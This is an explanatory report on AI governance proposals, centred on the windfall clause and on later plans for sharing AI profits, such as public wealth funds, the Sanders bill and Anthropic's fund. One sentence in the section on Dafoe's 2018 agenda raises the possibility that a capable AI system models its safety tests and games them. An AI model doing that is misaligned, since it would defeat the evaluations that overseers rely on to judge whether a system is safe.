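# AI governance proposals that found no institutional home

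## What did the early AI governance agendas propose, and what counts as an institutional home?

AI governance is the field concerned with who gets to build and use advanced artificial intelligence, under what rules, and for whose benefit. It took shape in the late 2010s, mostly in a few university centres and think tanks, and by 2024 its researchers had put forward a great many proposals. Governments took up some of them, but others were barely implemented, if at all.

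Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is the clearest example of a proposal that governments adopted. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can or will do, and its result is usually a score or a pass or fail. In November 2023 the British government founded the AI Safety Institute to run such tests on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The United States soon set up a counterpart inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but testing remained part of their work. Here, "safety institute" means any government body that tests and studies frontier AI, whatever its official name.

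The windfall clause has no comparable institutional home. It is a binding promise that an AI company makes in advance to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. Researchers at the University of Oxford worked the idea out in some detail, but no government has given an office the job of promoting, drafting or enforcing it. Yet both ideas have roots in the same 2018 research agenda.

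### Dafoe's agenda of 2018

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) set out what he thought the new field should study. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, was then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview published three months before the agenda, he said the group had almost a dozen people. He said in the agenda's preface that he was writing for readers who already prioritized extreme risks.

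The agenda consists mostly of questions, which rest on an argument about externalities, or harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. The worst harms from advanced AI would fall largely on people who had no part in building it, many of them in other countries or not yet born, so its developers have too little reason to prevent them. Dafoe drew the strong, though hedged, conclusion that building the right institutions was "plausibly close to" both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks.

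Allan Dafoe's "AI Governance: A Research Agenda" (2018) divided the field into three clusters and compared them to parts of planning a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to what can physically be built, given factors like the price and strength of steel. AI politics corresponds to the competing interests of developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance corresponds to the master plan that people would agree on if they could cooperate well enough.

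Evaluations trace back to the technical landscape section of Dafoe's agenda. Dafoe asked which AI capabilities were most worth tracking, and whether anyone could construct "sensible, tractable, strategically relevant measures of performance". An appendix on forecasting says a good target would be unambiguous, publicly observable, closely tied to the event that matters, and hard to reach by some trick without the real capability. He also recorded an objection that still applies to safety testing. A test may fail to show that a powerful system is safe, because the system may be too complex for its overseers to understand, or clever enough to model the test and game it.

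Dafoe discussed inequality under AI politics. He argued that markets for digital products tend towards a few winners because the products cost almost nothing to copy, and that AI both widens the range of products companies can digitise and displaces middle-class jobs. As machines approach human ability, he expected labour's share of income to shrink and capital's share to grow, which would raise overall inequality because capital is more unequally distributed than the ability to work. He expected the public to demand redistribution from the dominant firms, but worried that governments would struggle to do this if the firms could move to wherever taxes were lowest. He asked whether states could negotiate and enforce a global tax system to stop that.

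On concentrated power, Dafoe listed six things that shape whether a government stays liberal and democratic: the distribution of wealth, and technologies for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. Advanced AI could change all of them, though not always for the worse, since personal AI advisers or better tools for organising might strengthen citizens. Dictators have historically needed officers and troops who were willing to carry out repression, and the most specific danger is that autonomous weapons could remove that need. Dafoe called for governance safeguards but did not design any. He told Wiblin and Harris that the danger could arise from the AI techniques of the time, with more data, sensors and computing power.

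International institutions get the most developed treatment of the three. Dafoe described four models for an international body, in rising order of strength:

- a safety agency that sets standards, so that everyone knows what compliance means;
- an agency that also verifies compliance and rules on violations, after which it authorises states to impose sanctions, on the pattern of the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency;
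- an institution with enough power to enforce the rules itself;
- an authority that controls the dangerous technology directly and holds a monopoly on it, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

He thought the standards agency was feasible and "almost certainly worth pursuing", but he was less sure about the stronger models. He argued that cooperation is more likely when the parties see a strong common interest, trust each other, agree on what counts as compliance, can verify it quickly and publicly, lose little if the other side cheats, and have little reason to cheat themselves. He thought AI did poorly on the last four of these conditions. He had some hope because states might recognise a shared existential danger, and because he then considered relations between China and the West relatively cooperative by the standards of past arms races.

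The windfall clause grew out of the ideal governance cluster. Dafoe suggested that it might be possible to secure collective commitments to share future wealth before anyone knows who will hold it. A promise that would be very expensive later is cheap now because people discount the distant future, an extra billion matters less to somebody already immensely rich, and no company can be confident of winning. Dafoe also conceded that ideal governance was the "least developed" cluster, both in his document and in the field.

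Dafoe's later slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, added a fourth cluster, policy, for turning long-term goals into near-term action. His example was the windfall clause, with a threshold of, say, a trillion dollars in annual profits. The field's leading centre was by then promoting profit-sharing as practical policy, so it is hard to argue that the idea found no institutional home because nobody had thought of it.

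The slides also separate three sources of risk: accidents, misuse and structure. Structural risk arises from the situation AI creates among people, companies and states, even when every system works as intended. One of Dafoe's examples from 2018 is AI making nuclear war more likely by upsetting the military balance faster than states could adjust. Testing one model at a time would be a poor way to find such a risk.

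A structural proposal would change who holds power, wealth or legal responsibility, rather than test or fix a particular model. Examples include the windfall clause, safeguards against AI-enabled power grabs (in which a person or small group uses advanced AI to seize power illegitimately), strong international institutions, and liability-first regulation, which relies mainly on making developers pay for harm. Structural proposals don't always focus on structural risk. Liability rules, for instance, change who bears responsibility but deal largely with accidents and misuse. The 2018 agenda hardly covers liability, though it mentions litigation as one of several pressures that might bring companies' incentives into line after a few accidents.

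### The inventory by 2023

Five years later the field had moved from asking questions to making many proposals. The fullest inventory is Matthijs Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), an Institute for Law & AI literature review. Maas sorts the literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could act and by what means, and work that makes recommendations. The recommendations for new policies, laws and institutions alone fall into nine groups.

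| Kind of proposal | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pauses | A temporary halt to training above a set threshold; a permanent moratorium on some forms of AI |
| Licensing | Registration, safety standards and enforcement for frontier developers |
| Company safety practices | Responsible scaling policies; certification schemes |
| Rules on inputs | Monitoring of chip supply chains; mechanisms built into chips; public data trusts |
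| National bodies | A US "AI Control Council"; a European AI agency or office |
| International research bodies | A "CERN for AI"; a joint US-China project |
| Bilateral steps | Confidence-building measures; safety dialogues |
| Treaties | A global cap on computing power; a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" |
| International governance bodies | An organisation that certifies countries' AI oversight |

Several of these groups contain many rival versions of one idea. For instance, Maas names eleven proposals for international research bodies and says that several other lists leave out many proposals.

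Maas covers the structural proposals unevenly. He lists the windfall clause among the ways AI companies might cooperate, near bug bounties, third-party audits and publication norms, rather than among the policy recommendations. Liability appears mainly as one of many bodies of existing law that legislatures could amend. Several groups of proposals cover international institutions. No group is devoted to preventing a domestic power grab, although in 2018 Dafoe had asked for safeguards against repression. None is devoted to sharing wealth, although a proposal called "AI for shared prosperity" is listed among the research bodies.

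Those gaps suggest that some ideas stalled well before any government could reject them, but a missing heading may only mean that Maas had not found the papers. He estimated that he had captured at best about 70% of the work on many of the questions he covered, and he noted that the literature describing the problem was better organised than the literature proposing solutions.

### A scale of uptake

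An institutional home for a proposal is a body with a mandate, staff and budget that includes the proposal in its continuing work. Because the work must continue, a sentence in a summit declaration does not qualify, nor does a recommendation from a commission that then dissolves or a grant for a single paper.

Since most proposals fall somewhere between total neglect and a government institute, it helps to have steps in between:

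1. Named in an agenda. Somebody has written the idea down as worth working on.
2. Studied. Researchers have worked out how it would operate and what might go wrong.
3. Funded as a continuing programme. A sponsor (a funder, government, company or institute that pays for the work or champions it) keeps people on it from year to year, so that the work can survive the departure of one author.
4. Mandated to a public body. A government has made it part of an agency's job.
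5. Made binding. Somebody has an enforceable duty to comply.

A proposal can find a private home in a university centre or a non-profit institute at step 3, and a public home from step 4 onward. The robotic-repression problem was at step 1 in 2018, because Dafoe had named it and asked others to study it.

Proposals do not always move through the steps in order. If a company signed a windfall clause that courts would enforce as a contract, the proposal could reach step 5 for that company without involving any public agency. Proposals can also move backward. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the most advanced closed AI models, and in May, under a new administration, it announced that it was withdrawing the rule. A proposal may also be at different steps in different countries, so a rating is of little use unless it specifies a place and a date.

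### The proposals that governments adopted

Four adopted proposals serve as the comparison group.

- Evaluations reached step 4 with the British institute and step 5 in the European Union, where the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office.
- Company frontier safety policies, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities would trigger which precautions, reached step 5 in California, where a 2025 law makes large developers publish and follow such policies and the attorney general can take violators to court.
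- Chip export controls reached step 5 in October 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- Protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to obtain the model itself) reached step 5 in the European Union, where the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the same class of models and the AI Office again supervises.

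An institution can adopt a proposal that does not work, or one whose effectiveness experts dispute. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, compared five proposals for governing frontier AI in the United States, which came from industry, academia, civil society, and federal and state government. Most relied on skilled staff and on formal processes and frameworks, but they differed on which techniques were most effective at reducing the risks. Governments may therefore have chosen among proposals on grounds other than proven effectiveness.

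Chip export controls also fit awkwardly in this group. They are highly structural, since they aim to affect which countries hold advanced computing power, yet the US government adopted them. So governments' reluctance to adopt structural proposals cannot fully explain why some proposals succeed and others fail. It may matter a great deal whose power a proposal would reduce.

### Four candidate explanations

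Four explanations for the pattern seem worth testing.

- Fit with security agencies: governments adopt what their defence, intelligence and export-control officials can recognise as a security problem.
- Ease of measurement: an agency can more readily take on a proposal if the work yields a score, a count or a pass or fail.
- Funders' interests: the few philanthropies and companies that paid for the field's early work decided, by what they supported, which ideas were ready for governments to use.
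- Political timing: proposals succeed when they are ready during a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a willing government coincide.

Dafoe anticipated part of this in 2018, when he advised researchers that a question was more likely to be neglected if answering it did not directly add to some actor's profit or power. A windfall clause would cost its signatory money, and a safeguard against power grabs would constrain the officials who have to enact it. Governments may also have passed over some of these proposals because they were vague, unworkable or premature.

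Explaining why some proposals were never adopted requires comparing them with proposals that were. A trait common to the unadopted proposals helps explain their failure only if the adopted ones tend to lack it. For example, a lack of support in security agencies would be a weaker explanation if it were true of every unadopted proposal but also of two adopted ones.

Even then, the comparison is limited because there are only about eight cases and the candidate causes overlap. Chip controls, for example, suit security agencies, and chips are also easy to count. With so few cases, one can rule out an explanation or show that it is not enough on its own, but not say how much each cause contributed. It also helps to consider proposals that had the supposed advantages and still failed. No state has adopted a global cap on computing power, even though engineers can measure computing power and a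 cap would directly address fears about dangerous technology.

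## What is the windfall clause, and has any AI company signed one?

As of October 2026, no AI company has announced signing a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest when it capped its investors' returns in 2019, but it dropped the cap in 2025.

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe said that people at the Oxford institute liked the idea but had done little with it because a promise to give away a fortune might breach company directors' duties to shareholders. O'Keefe looked into the legal question as an intern in 2018, decided that it was not particularly hard, and became lead author of the full proposal.

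### How the promise would work

A company would sign the windfall clause before any single firm had a serious chance of earning a windfall. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a short conference version of the proposal, defines a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI, which would be hard to audit. The full report, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), instead defines it as annual pre-tax profit above about 1% of gross world product, the combined output of every country. This threshold rises as the world economy grows.

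A "windfall function" determines how much a company owes, and it works like income tax brackets. O'Keefe and colleagues offered theirs only as an illustration. The dollar figures below assume world output of $117 trillion, roughly the International Monetary Fund's estimate for 2025.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | Up to $117 billion | 0% |
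| 0.1–1% | $117 billion to $1.17 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.17 trillion to $11.7 trillion | 20% |
| 10–100% | Above $11.7 trillion | 50% |

A company whose profit equals 2% of world output, or $2.34 trillion, would owe nothing on the first $117 billion, 1% of the next $1.053 trillion (about $10.5 billion), and 20% of the remaining $1.17 trillion ($234 billion). The total is about $244.5 billion, or a little over 10% of its profit. Since each rate applies only within its own bracket, the company always keeps more by earning more.

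The 1% bracket is mainly for practice. Small early payments would get the company used to paying and prompt the recipients to organise while little money was at stake. They would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the only company they could find in the 1% bracket, which starts at profits of 0.1% of world output, was Saudi Aramco, the state oil producer. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the leading designer of AI chips, Nvidia, have both passed 0.1% since then. Alphabet earned roughly $159 billion before tax in 2025, so it would have owed 1% of the roughly $42 billion above the threshold, or $420 million. For comparison, the drug maker Gilead Sciences gave $447 million in 2015, more cash than any other company that year.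 Nvidia earned about $120 billion after tax in its fiscal year to January 2026. Both companies are still far from the 20% rate, which Alphabet would reach only if its profit grew more than sevenfold.

The money would go to a "distributor", the other party to the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three versions: a fund whose expert managers pay for the most cost-effective welfare projects, a fund that applies AI to the United Nations' development goals, and a Windfall Trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. They worried about governments or companies capturing the distributor. One safeguard would stop the welfare fund's managers from approving grants that mainly benefit their own countries. Another would give an outside party a contractual right to sue if managers misused the money, because usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers.

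*Democratising AI* (2023) places the windfall clause among several ways to share AI profits, as a middle-ground option for those who doubt that taxation would be enough. O'Keefe and colleagues also supported taxation, but they thought a global tax was politically infeasible and a national tax would mostly benefit the country that levied it. A company could sign a windfall clause without waiting for legislation.

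### Is it lawful, and would it bind?

The legal argument rests mostly on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware allows companies to give to charity, and its courts usually defer to directors' business decisions, but a gift must be reasonable. Judges have used the federal limit on corporate charitable deductions as a rough guide to what is reasonable. That limit was 10% of taxable income when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, and a company with a large enough windfall would owe more than that under the clause.

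O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should look at the expected cost on the day of signing. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 and so owing $488 billion every year. At a 10% annual discount rate, those payments would be worth about $65 billion in 2019, and the 1% probability reduces the expected cost to $649 million. They compare this to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, and the options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. The grant looks excessive in hindsight, but it was probably reasonable at the time.

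This argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. By the same formula, a 10% chance of the same payments starting in ten years would cost about $170 billion, which a board would find much harder to defend as a reasonable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues recognized this and called the project time-sensitive.

The clause would be enforceable as an ordinary contract if the distributor gave something in return, such as publicity for the company's donations. If it gave nothing, O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would still enforce the promise, because they have traditionally favoured pledges to charity. Courts in stricter states, such as California and New York, require evidence that somebody acted on the pledge, but setting up the distributor should count. Shareholders would have about three years from signing to challenge the deal. All of this seems plausible, but no court has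 ruled on a windfall clause.

### Why rivals might want to sign

O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that signing would bring a company goodwill, help it recruit idealistic researchers and make governments less inclined to expropriate it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) found that sharing the windfall makes the race to develop transformative AI less dangerous, which is a stronger motive to sign.

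"Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" extends an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Firms also have a level of "enmity", e, which measures how bad it is for them if a rival wins. At e = 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as disaster.

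If the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, its best choice is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. So a leader with a narrow lead over a hated rival will cut corners. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

The clause requires the winner to donate a share τ of the prize. Firms may value donations less than their own profits, and d measures how much less, from 0, where a donated dollar is as good as a kept one, to 1, where it is as bad as disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), because losing matters less when the winner keeps less. If the winner donates half the prize and d = 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The same leader now chooses s = 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%, so the leader is much more likely to win a prize, although it must give up part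 of it.

Bova and colleagues then asked how much firms could dislike the donations and still gain from pledging the entire prize, which removes the risk of disaster in the model. In their standard case, with two firms, the limit is about d = 0.4. Putting five firms into their formula raises the limit to about 0.67, because a crowded race is both less safe and harder to win. Greater enmity and smaller gaps in capability also raise it, which is why they found that firms join more often when competition is more dangerous.

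This relies on generous assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, disaster hurts all firms equally, and all of them understand the risk. Bova and colleagues also found that firms rarely want to abandon the clause once they learn who is ahead, though the leader would like to renegotiate it. But the model assumes that the winner pays, even though paying no longer makes the winner safer once the race is over and the world has survived. Bova and colleagues say the largest concern is whether firms can trust their rivals to honour their commitments.

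### Objections and replies

Investors might prefer companies that have not signed, because those companies can offer them more of the upside, and this could leave the more public-spirited firms short of capital. O'Keefe and colleagues called the concern valid and suggested paying the distributor in shares that rank below those of new investors. A former equity analyst objected in the comments on *FHI Report*, a 2020 post introducing the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that the form of payment hardly matters, because a company can swap cash for shares at will. Exempting new shares would protect new investors, but a start-up could then raise money until the clause covered only about 1% of its shares, and buy those back. O'Keefe answered that the best option was probably to issue a special low-ranking class of shares at signing, while they were worth little, and hold them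 in trust. If every competitor signed, as in the model, investors would have no unsigned rival to prefer, at least until a new one appeared.

The clause also acts as a tax on capital. In the same discussion, a commenter called Larks cited a well-known economic result, associated with Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, that taxing investment slows long-run growth and makes everyone poorer, including workers. In Larks's example, a corporate tax of about 25% and a windfall rate of 50% would cut a project's return from 20% to 5%. O'Keefe accepted that the clause would discourage some innovation and that the report had not dealt adequately with this literature, but he thought the benefits probably outweighed the loss. The example is extreme because the 50% rate applies only to profits above a tenth of world output. At the 20% rate, the same project would return 11%.

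Companies might instead move their profits out of reach. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that the clause cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries, and count the proceeds of selling AI assets as profit. That would block the obvious tricks, but with so much money at stake, a company could pay for a long search for less obvious ones. In *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022), O'Keefe published a critique that Leike, an AI safety researcher, had written two years earlier. Leike imagined a company with annual profits of $11 trillion, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for a single year. If the original drafting had cost $10 million, the company could outspend the drafters by a million to one. He doubted that one side in a legal case had ever outspent the other by much more than a thousand to one.

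The replies to Leike are fairly good. Legal spending has diminishing returns, and the recipients of a multi-trillion-dollar payment would have a strong incentive to fund their own lawyers. O'Keefe added that the clause should have few recipients, so that they could organise, and should require the company to pay their legal fees.

A worse problem may be that a company could break the promise and pay little for it. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student, examines what English courts would do if a company broke the contract before its windfall arrived, say by selling a promising system to a buyer who had not signed. A judge might dismiss the future windfall as "remote speculation" and award almost nothing. The court also would not order the company to keep its promise if that meant breaking a contract with a good-faith buyer. A rational company would then usually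 be better off defaulting. The essay recommends two fixes, though it describes neither as foolproof. The contract could let a panel of experts set the damages, and it could promise a unique class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order the delivery of something irreplaceable.

A company and its distributor could also agree to revise the promise, which makes the choice of distributor crucial. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a forum post from early 2023, argues that managers would in practice direct the money, and that chief executives with strong political views would therefore race harder, since the winner would control an immense charitable fund. One commenter pointed out that under the 2020 report's proposal, the money would go to bodies outside the company's control. The post's author replied that he knew of no firm that had made such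 a pledge and set up a legally binding trust.

### OpenAI's profit cap

No company seems to have signed since. Jason Valenti, a product manager who recently proposed reviving the clause, wrote that it had "mostly sat on the shelf". That is only an outsider's impression, but a company is unlikely to have signed secretly, because much of the benefit to it would come from announcing it had signed.

OpenAI's profit cap was the closest real-world equivalent to a windfall clause. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and in 2019 created a company to raise money from investors. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Unlike a windfall clause, the cap depended on each investor's return, not on the company's share of world output. Above the cap, it was much stricter than O'Keefe's function, because the non-profit would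 receive everything.

OpenAI could also change the cap. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 3,800 times the investment after twenty years. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not with many strong competitors. OpenAI would have ordinary shares instead.

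The restructuring took effect in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received about 26% of its shares. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to acquire more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years.

Whether the public lost out depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Under the old terms, the non-profit might have received little unless investors reached their caps, whereas its shares are already valuable. But the old terms would have given it more in an extreme boom, the scenario the windfall clause was meant for. If a $1 billion investment capped at 100 times grew to $500 billion, the non-profit would have collected $400 billion of it. Now the investor would keep the whole amount, and the non-profit would have only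 the gains on its own shares and whatever the warrant yields.

The episode also supports the objection about investors. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, said in 2025 that it would cut a planned $40 billion investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year. That condition covered the whole corporate structure, so it doesn't show how much the cap alone deterred investors. The cap reached step 5 on the scale of uptake, where it was binding on one company, but has since moved back down. The windfall clause has stayed at step 2 because researchers have studied it but nobody runs a continuing programme to get it signed.

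### Why nobody owned it

Only AI companies could sign the clause, and each had reason to wait. The first to sign would face the investor problem alone, while a general statement about benefiting humanity would earn some of the same goodwill without a financial commitment. Because the trigger was distant, signing had a low expected cost, but no company ever faced a deadline.

Governments had no obvious role, because O'Keefe and colleagues had designed the clause to work without them at first. A finance ministry that wanted a share of AI profits could tax them, which it already knew how to do. The distributor would have had a strong interest in getting companies to sign, but it would not exist until one did. The eventual beneficiaries were everyone in the world, but each had only a tiny stake in an unlikely event.

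That left the researchers, who could not sign the clause themselves. O'Keefe was working at OpenAI by the time the report appeared, and the company had helped to fund it. He planned further conversations with OpenAI and with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies and civil society groups together. No company signed, and critics later complained that nobody had even drafted the documents. The law student who found the remedies problem had set out to check the clause against the law of seven jurisdictions, but shelved the project in 2023 because of other research commitments.

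## Who has taken up the sharing of AI gains since 2025, and in what form?

No one signed the windfall clause, but in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Donald Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic all floated other ways for the public to share in AI companies' success. Unlike the clause, most of their plans would share out company stock rather than profits, and would benefit Americans rather than the whole world.

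### From a research question to a bill

The Windfall Trust is a non-profit with a small staff dedicated to the subject. It grew out of a project at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. It shares its name with one of the recipients that O'Keefe and colleagues outlined for windfall payments, and it began with a similarly global aim, to create an institution that would give everyone in the world some basic assets. Its Policy Atlas catalogues what governments could do if AI disrupts work and incomes, such as retraining workers, taxing AI companies or setting up public funds. It therefore treats the sharing of gains mainly as a matter for public policy, whereas the windfall clause relied on a private contract.

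AI companies were drawing up similar lists. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published policy ideas for several degrees of economic disruption, including national wealth funds with stakes in AI companies for the most severe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put more weight on taxes in a June 2026 essay. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him as arguing that much of the workforce will probably need long-term income support if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. Taxes on the relevant companies, or a higher capital gains tax, could pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

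In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, which is an investment fund owned by the public, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas the company called "early and exploratory". According to AP's *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the fund would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, whether or not they own shares. OpenAI received more than 400 responses and offered research grants of up to $100,000, but did not say who would put money into the fund.

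These ideas spread while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list on the stock market at valuations around a trillion dollars. In a poll cited by The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Politicians were reacting to the fortunes already being made and to job losses they expected. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, found no evidence of widespread job losses as of July.

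### The talks about a 5% stake

Sanders called for public ownership of half the AI industry in a *New York Times* article on 1 June 2026. Within a week, Chen (2026) relayed reports in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* that the administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI. That month, Trump told reporters he would meet AI companies to discuss arrangements in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner".

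The *Financial Times* reported in early July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* valued that stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE Funds For $30B Funding* reported that by October OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the same stake worth about $70 billion.

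OpenAI's executives suggested that all the leading American AI companies put 5% of their equity into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaska's fund invests the state's oil wealth, and the state pays residents a yearly dividend from part of the earnings. The talks were at an early stage, and the *Financial Times*' sources thought a deal might need an act of Congress. It was also unclear whether other companies would join. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

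### How the Sanders bill would work

Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, numbered S. 4825 in the Senate, would compel companies to take part. Roll Call and the Congressional Research Service describe its main steps:

1. An AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of 50% of its equity, in shares instead of cash.
2. A company with other lines of business would have to separate its AI operations, so that the tax applied only to them. Further rules would stop companies from moving abroad to avoid it.
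3. The shares would go into a federal fund under a seven-member commission, which the president would appoint and the Senate would confirm.
4. The government would receive the votes, board representation and other governance rights attached to the shares.
5. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year on payments to the public and on services such as education, health care and housing.

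A company could make the transfer by issuing as many new shares as it already had. Existing investors would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

Sanders intends his fund to govern AI companies as well as collect money from them. Half the votes would be enough to block a shareholder resolution, and he wants the commission to oppose decisions that could cause widespread job losses. He said the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no". Such a power is not central to OpenAI's plan.

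Whether the fund could pay for all its intended uses is less certain. MoveOn's *Tell Congress*, a petition in favour of the bill, cites an estimate of nearly $7 trillion for the fund. At that size, the 5% allowance would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Sanders estimated the first annual dividend at about $1,000 per person, which would leave very little of the allowance for housing or health care.

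The fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders said the cash would come from the companies' dividends. He acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Companies normally pay the same dividend on every share, and the government would own only half the shares, so to provide it with $350 billion they would have to pay out $700 billion in total, more than four times Alphabet's pre-tax profit in 2025. The payments would probably start much smaller than Sanders suggested, unless the companies borrowed money or used what they had raised from investors.

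The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or their shareholders might also challenge the bill as unconstitutional, but it did not say on what grounds. One possibility is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Sanders can answer that the transfer is a tax, which requires no compensation, but a court might doubt that a demand for half of a company, with half of the control, is a tax. Even if it is, it might be a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a national tax on wealth is direct. A voluntary 5% contribution would avoid most of these problems.

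### Anthropic's own fund

In October 2026, about a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced the closest thing to a windfall clause. It said it would commit 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, report that the board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. Like the windfall function, this could give away a larger share the more the company succeeds.

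How much the fund would grow depends on details that Anthropic had not yet disclosed, including the baseline. If the company's value rises to ten times the baseline and each 50% increase builds on the previous one, the company would pass five steps and the fund could reach 15%. If each step is instead half of the original baseline, the company would pass 18 steps and the fund could reach 41%. The board could also decline to add anything.

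IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* (2026) valued the initial 5% at $75 billion to $100 billion, based on pre-listing estimates. Anthropic said that roughly 20% of its shares would serve the public good once other pledges were included. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), those pledges include a promise by the founders to donate 80% of their wealth and a programme that matches employees' equity donations.

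The promise is weak because nobody outside Anthropic seems able to enforce it. Anthropic planned to set up the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company. AP's experts pointed out that such a company can pay individuals directly in a way an ordinary charity could not. However, it can disclose less, and it is exempt from the rule that private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their endowment each year. O'Keefe and colleagues had wanted the recipient to be a separate party that could hold the AI company to its contract. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told AP that Anthropic's move "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

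Anthropic's board decides on any additional shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees, elects the other four. Ordinary shareholders would therefore find it hard to block a generous decision, and the public would find it equally hard to force one.

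Elon Musk responded to the announcement by recommending that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. He then promised one share in SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, to every child in America in 2027. The National estimated that the SpaceX shares would be worth about $10.7 billion in total, or roughly $146 per child.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Voluntary or compulsory | What it shares | Who benefits | Trigger |
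|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause, as proposed in 2020 | Voluntary to sign, then binding | Profits | Everyone in the world | Annual profits above 0.1% of world output, with much higher rates above 1% |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Left open | Returns on a stake in AI-driven growth | Citizens | None; payments depend on returns |
| Reported 5% stake | Offered by OpenAI, but might need a law | Equity | The American public | A deal with the government |
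| S. 4825 | Compulsory | Equity, with voting rights | The American public | Annual AI sales above $200 million |
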